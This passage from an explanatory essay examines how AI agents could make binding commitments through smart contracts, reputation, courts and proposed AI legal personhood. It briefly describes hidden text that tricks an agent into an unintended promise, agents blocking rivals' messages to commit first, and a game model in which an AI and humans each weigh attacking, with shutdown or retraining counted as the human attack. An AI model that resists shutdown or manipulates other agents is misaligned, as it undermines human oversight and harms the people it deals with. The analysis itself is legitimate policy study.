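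*Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds a reason specific to language models. Legal contracts and public pledges work on people through threats and social norms, and nobody knows how reliably an agent will respond to either. A smart contract doesn't depend on them, because it runs regardless of what the agent now prefers, and the other party can read it. Agents could use smart contracts to fund shared projects, with everyone's money returned unless the pledges reach a target. They could also agree to avoid a risky activity as long as others do the same. The paper gives the example of future agents that run AI companies, which might commit not to build systems above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards.

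The second example is much harder than the first. A program can hold pledged money and return it, but it cannot hold a company's capacity to train models. The program would depend on reports of what each company had built, and any company could train a model that the program could not detect. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that many agreements need information from the physical world, and that smart contracts do not apply where no reliable source of that information exists.

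A program that nobody can override will also carry out a mistake. An agent that misunderstands its user might commit the user's money to a project the user opposes, and the user could not withdraw it because of the same feature that made the commitment credible to others. Returning deposits after a deadline, as the exchange-game escrow does, limits the damage from a stalled deal but does not help once a mistaken payment has gone through. Limiting how much the agent may commit helps more.

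### Contracts about contracts

A side contract, as Landis and Schwartzbach use the term, is a program that plays on someone's behalf in an existing game. In their simplest example, player 2 holds a coin and may give it to player 1, who can then set off a nuclear weapon that harms both. Without contracts, player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 would never carry out the threat. If player 1 first deploys a contract that will detonate the weapon unless the coin arrives, player 2 hands it over. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to letting that player commit first while the other responds. Giving the other player a contract as well changes the outcome again.

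The exchange-game escrow is open to the same move. Before depositing, A could deploy a side contract that holds its unit and places it in the escrow only if B also pays A 0.9. B would get 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 from agreeing and 1 from refusing, so B agrees, and A ends with 2.9. B could protect itself by first deploying a contract that refuses any such demand. If both act at once, neither can back down and the trade fails, as it did for Schelling's buyer and seller whose binding letters crossed in the post. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to commit first, even by blocking other agents' messages.

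Landis and Schwartzbach also found a side contract that defeats Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's escrow for files. The seller binds itself to send the file only if the buyer has bound itself to reject it falsely. With the earlier numbers, a buyer who agrees gets a file worth 10, pays 6 and loses its deposit of 3, which leaves 1, while a buyer who refuses gets nothing. The seller receives its price either way, so this version of the attack assumes a seller who will harm the buyer when it loses nothing by doing so. A deposit above 4 would stop the attack here, but Landis and Schwartzbach say that no deposit is large enough in the full protocol, where a seller can also threaten to send garbage.

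They found a second escrow that resists every such contract. Its buyer can dispute a delivery. If the seller contests the dispute, an outside arbiter decides who gets the money, and by then each side has put down a deposit equal to the price. This works as long as the arbiter is wrong less than half of the time. The seller can no longer gain by forcing a false dispute, because the arbiter may rule against it. The escrow without an arbiter, which was designed to let people trade without trusting any third party, does not resist them all.

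## Sanctions from other parties and courts

The arbiter in that last escrow can award only what the two sides have deposited. Outsiders can impose much larger losses on A after a breach. Future partners can refuse to trade with it, and a court can order someone to pay money that was never in escrow. These sanctions meet the test for binding an action if A expects them when it chooses whether to deliver.

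### Lost future business

Suppose A plays the exchange game repeatedly, perhaps with a new partner each time, and that after each round another follows with probability d. Partners deliver to A until they hear that it has broken a promise. If A withholds from a partner who delivered, future partners learn of it with probability q and refuse to deliver to A from then on.

Withholding once gives A 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. If the news spreads, A gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is d + d² + d³ + …, which equals d / (1 − d). Keeping the promise therefore pays when

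q × d / (1 − d) ≥ 1

which is the same as d ≥ 1 / (1 + q).

| Chance that partners learn of a breach (q) | Smallest d at which keeping the promise pays | Average number of rounds at that d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |

If B has only its own word against A's denial, few strangers will believe it, and q might be 0.1. If B can show them a signed promise and a carrier's record that nothing arrived, q might be 0.9. The threshold then falls from 0.91 to 0.53, so an agent needs to expect only two or three trades, rather than eleven, to have enough reason to be honest. The signature changes what A does here, but only through how other parties respond. If partners don't check the evidence, or trade with A anyway, q is zero and no d below 1 is high enough.

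Partners have a reason to carry out this sanction, because anyone who expects A to withhold does better by withholding too. The same incentive can also lead to a worse outcome, in which everyone withholds from the first round because they expect everyone else to.

False reports weaken the sanction. If partners wrongly blame an honest A with probability e in each round, the threshold becomes 1 / (1 + q − 2e). The error rate counts twice because mistakes make honesty look more like cheating and also reduce the value of a good reputation. With e = 0.05, the threshold is 0.56 when q is 0.9. When q is 0.1, the threshold is 1, so A never does better by keeping promises. Signatures also help a little, since a rival cannot forge a promise from A, but a partner that traded with A can still falsely deny receiving the unit.

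Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because both sides can see the future deals they would lose by cheating. When there are no future deals, he suggested creating them by dividing the agreement into small steps. Two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does can make many small contributions, so that neither ever risks more than one of them. A and B could likewise swap their units a tenth at a time. An agent that cheats on one swap gains 0.1, but loses the 0.1 it would have gained from each remaining swap. Backward induction still predicts cheating from the start, because each agent gains by cheating on the last swap, which removes the reason to cooperate on the earlier ones. But an agent that wrongly trusts its partner loses a tenth of a unit instead of a whole one.

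### Names that cost nothing

All this depends on future partners recognising A. A can make a new key for free, so it can withhold, discard its old key and return as a stranger. If strangers get the same trust as everyone else, A collects 3 in every round, and B's evidence is about a key that A no longer uses.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick concluded in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that where people can change names freely, others have to distrust newcomers, including honest ones. In the exchange game, partners could demand that every newcomer deliver once and get nothing back. An established agent that cheats and returns under a new name gains 1 now but gets 0 instead of 2 in the next round, so cheating doesn't pay if d is at least one half. An honest newcomer gives up the same 2 units.

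AI agents make the problem harder because an operator can run many copies under one key. Suppose d and q are both 0.9, so that A loses 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 units on average from the damage to its reputation. That outweighs the gain of 1 from cheating one partner. But if the operator starts nine copies on the same day and all nine cheat, the gain is 9 and the loss is still 8.1. Partners could refuse to deal with a key that has too many open trades if they had a way to see each other's trades.

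A record also may not describe the agent that now holds it. The Ethereum standard ERC-8004 identifies each agent by a token that the owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire a good record along with the token. The operator can also replace the model behind the key, as in the AP2 example, or restart the agent without any memory of what it did.

An agent set up for a single purchase has no future business, so its own d is zero, but the person or firm that runs it may go on trading for years. The sanction works only if partners attribute the breach to that principal and the principal cares enough to choose or instruct its agents differently.

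### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

ERC-8004 is the largest attempt so far to give agents a public reputation. In their June 2026 study, Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in its identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, from the launch on 29 January to 13 May 2026. They also fetched the files the entries pointed to and traced payments to the registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
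|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
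| Median cost of adding one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of these identities are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file describing them, and a single transaction could register up to 182 agents. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 feedback records.

The registry stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can rate it from another wallet. The researchers therefore flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first funds from the same source. This method could also link strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange, so the flagged shares may be somewhat too high. The evidence on payments doesn't depend on this method. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the kind that agents there use.

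The registry stores individual ratings and returns their average to anyone who asks for a score. Because it accepts almost any number as a rating, a single record can move that average to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one more record of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 doesn't solve the problem, because the median agent needs only one more top rating to reach an average of 90. Submitting that rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received $0.70.

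A blockchain accepts a record only from someone who can sign for the wallet, so the signatures on all this feedback are valid. They show which wallet gave a rating, but not whether its owner ever traded with the agent. A cheat can bury a bad review for less than a cent, which lowers q in the threshold, and a rival can ruin an honest agent's reputation for the same price, which raises e. Once e reaches half of q, no amount of future business makes honesty more profitable than cheating.

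The standard's designers left scoring to outside services, which could filter the records. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each record cite a settled payment or a confirmed task, that the registry limit each funder's influence, and that changing a score cost more when more money depends on it. They did not measure whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores. An earlier draft from Ethereum let a client leave feedback only with the agent's signed permission. That would keep strangers out, but a dishonest agent could sign permissions for its own wallets, and according to the draft, fake reviewers could still inflate scores.

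Better records might still not be enough, since reputation produced much less cooperation than contracts did even in CoopEval, where the records were accurate.

### Contracts made by software

A court can act against whoever used a key. Schelling pointed out that textbooks list being sued among a corporation's legal privileges, and explained that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Few people would lend money to a company that could not be sued.

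The threat of a lawsuit works like a stake, except that nobody has to lock up money in advance. Contract law generally tries to put the injured side where it would have been if the other side had kept the promise. So if B has delivered and A has not, somebody owes B 2, which is what A's unit was worth to B. If B would win with probability p, and A cares about the money, A expects 3 − 2p from withholding and 2 from delivering, so the threat is enough to deter A when p is at least one half. But if a suit costs more than B expects to recover, A can ignore the threat, and many trades between software agents will be too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

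A lawsuit also needs a defendant, and under current law courts look for a person or firm behind the agent. American law settled much of this before language models existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has since adopted, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer. Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* enacts that rule in the same words.

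The official comments treat such an agent as a tool, and as a general rule whoever employs a tool is responsible for its results. The intention required for a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. If a firm's computer issues a purchase order when stock runs low, the order counts as the firm's own act. A signature helps B show whose act a message was. The comments list public and private keys among the ways to do this, and note that a security procedure may be needed to answer a claim that a hacker intervened.

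The drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and said that courts might interpret "electronic agent" accordingly, but did not say how. They also let people undo mistakes they make when dealing with a machine, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, if the machine offered no chance to correct the error and they report it promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them. The rule doesn't cover the machine's own errors, which fall mainly under the ordinary law of mistake.

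The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which countries may enact or adapt. Under the Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2025), nobody may deny a contract's validity solely because no person reviewed the system's actions or because the contract's terms are in computer code. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act a system's output is. Otherwise, it counts as the act of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the output was unexpected. The accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A party cannot escape the consequences of breaking the law or a binding contract merely because it used an automated system.

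California has adopted a similar rule for claims of harm. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected such an argument from Air Canada, whose website chatbot had misled a passenger about refunds. Neither the statute nor the ruling deals specifically with contracts between two agents.

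### What the agent was allowed to promise

Suppose A's principal told it to promise at most five units, and A signs a promise to deliver fifty. If A is only a tool, the promise looks like the principal's own, and the private instruction makes little difference. Under agency law, the rules about people who act on behalf of others, the result depends on what authority the principal gave and what B could reasonably believe about it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that the concerns behind these rules (what an agent may do, how to stop it going rogue, what third parties know) arise again with AI. The Model Law leaves agency law in place, so both approaches could come up in the same dispute.

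The Model Law also has an optional article on unexpected actions. B may not rely on an action by A if A's principal could not reasonably have expected it and B knew, or should have known, that the principal did not expect it. If B hides text in a message that tricks A into promising ten units for one, B could hardly claim not to know that the promise was unexpected, so it probably could not hold A's principal to it. If a stranger planted the text and B noticed nothing, the principal would probably remain bound unless some other rule of contract law released it. The article thus puts most of the risk of an agent being manipulated on the person who chose to use it.

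Both kinds of case depend on whether B knew of the limit, so B benefits from seeing the agent's instructions before relying on its promise. A signed mandate like the ones in AP2 can show B the limit, and a judge can check the mandate later.

The limit on an agent's authority is harder to establish when that authority was delegated several times. *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026) describes an organisation that authorises an employee, who configures an agent, which calls on other agents and services. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues that it is no longer enough to ask whether a person or account had authority, because someone must also ask whether every step that mattered stayed within the principal's instructions. If B has to prove four steps, and has an independent 80% chance of proving each one, its chance of winning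 is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, which is below the one half needed to deter A.

### Defendants who cannot pay

A judgment is worth only what B can collect. Suppose a company with 10 units of assets runs A and enters a hundred trades. It gains 100 units by breaking every promise. If it pays the gain out to its owners before the judgments arrive, and no court recovers the money, the hundred injured partners have 10 units to share. In Schelling's example, a contractor who has no assets to pay damages, in a country that doesn't imprison debtors, may be unable to make a bargain at all, however honest its intentions.

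Sometimes there is no company to sue. Fisher and McCormack note that this depends largely on the payment method. A card payment can be traced to a bank that has checked its customer's identity, while a cryptocurrency wallet alone does not identify a person or jurisdiction and provides no way to recover the money. They also expect AI agents to create large numbers of false identities, with documents that pass verification. They propose requiring an identified human, a verified organisation, a recorded agreement under a named legal system, and provable limits on the agent's authority, all four together. McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association and Fisher runs the company Integra Ledger, so both could gain business from such a scheme, but they are right that there is a gap in accountability. A recorded agreement would also help with the problem in the 2023 block-proposer case, in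 which the judge stressed that Ethereum had no terms of use.

Some agents may have no identifiable owner. For these, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on maritime law, under which a ship itself can be arrested and sued. A claimant need not find the owner, because the ship is in the harbour and is worth money. Similarly, the law could grant a form of personhood to an ownerless agent so that a claimant would have someone to sue. The comparison is weakest on seizure, because an agent can move to a server in another country in minutes, leave a copy behind, and keep its funds where the authorities can't reach them.

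### Letting an AI system hold property and be sued

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) would give AI systems legal capacity for a different reason, so that humans and AI systems can believe each other's promises. They consider future systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and have goals that conflict with ours. Their starting model has the same structure as the exchange game. Humans and the AI can each attack the other or leave it alone, and for humans attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

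Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not deter it here. It already expects humans to shut it down if they can, so further punishment would leave it no worse off. A right not to be shut down also fails, because humans cannot credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grow more capable. A contract between humans and the AI not to destroy each other fails because nobody would be left to sue over a breach.

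Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injury, as corporations can. Humans might then promise computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. Each trade leaves both sides a little better off, and an attack would end all future trades. Losing those trades is the same sanction as in the repeated exchange game, and courts make each trade safe enough to begin.

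The effect depends on how much the trade is worth. Suppose peace brings each side a further T thousand points from trade, and any attack ends the trade at once. Against a peaceful opponent, peace is worth 3 + T and attacking is worth 5, so peace is at least as good if T is at least 2. Against an attacker, attacking is still better, worth 1 rather than 0. A side that expects peace with probability q therefore does at least as well by staying peaceful when q is at least 1 / (T − 1). This threshold is 50% if T is 3 and 10% if T is 11.

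The first objection is that T may not stay large for the AI. If machines come to do every job better than people, they may have little reason to trade with us. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may keep an advantage at some tasks for a long time, and that comparative advantage survives even after that. An AI that is better at everything can still gain by leaving some work to humans and spending its own time on more valuable work. This reply is sound, but it guarantees only that the gain from trade is above zero. Peace requires a gain larger than what the AI could get by seizing human resources, and comparative advantage doesn't ensure that.

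It can also be hard to identify who made the promise. A company is listed in a public register, but an AI system can run as a thousand copies, merge with another system, or move its property to a copy with no debts. *Against Coercion* (2026), which also proposes legal personhood for AI, leaves open how to tell apart agents that can be copied. Companies do similar things with subsidiaries, and courts have some experience of undoing them. The law could require an AI system to register and hold a minimum of assets before it signs anything, but this would bring back the cost of capital that made stakes expensive.

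Legal capacity could also shield the people behind the system from liability. If A itself becomes the party to its contracts, a firm could give it few assets and leave it to bear the liability. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that the law can choose which rights and duties a fictional person has. Legislators could therefore keep the principal liable alongside the AI. In an ordinary trade between two agents with solvent owners, B already has someone to sue under the present rule, so adding the AI as a defendant gains B almost nothing.

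The case for sanctioning the AI itself is stronger where its interests differ from its principal's, or where it has no principal. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines an agent that buys data, receives none, and sues to enforce the contract. An AI that can sue gives people a reason to keep their promises to it. The threat of being sued gives the AI a reason to keep its own promises only if it cares about what the court can take. An agent that doesn't care about keeping money, or doesn't plan beyond its current task, will not be deterred by the prospect of losing a judgment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* asks which other commitment devices would still be necessary even if future agents do respond to legal incentives.

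Salib and Goldstein present these rights as a foundation for later legal duties, and concede that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways. Owning property would also give a system more resources to pursue goals that conflict with humans' goals. That risk is easier to accept if courts can seize the property, which they can do only when someone under their authority controls it. A bank would freeze an AI system's account on a judge's order. If the AI alone held the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, a judge could order it to pay but would have to rely on the AI to obey.
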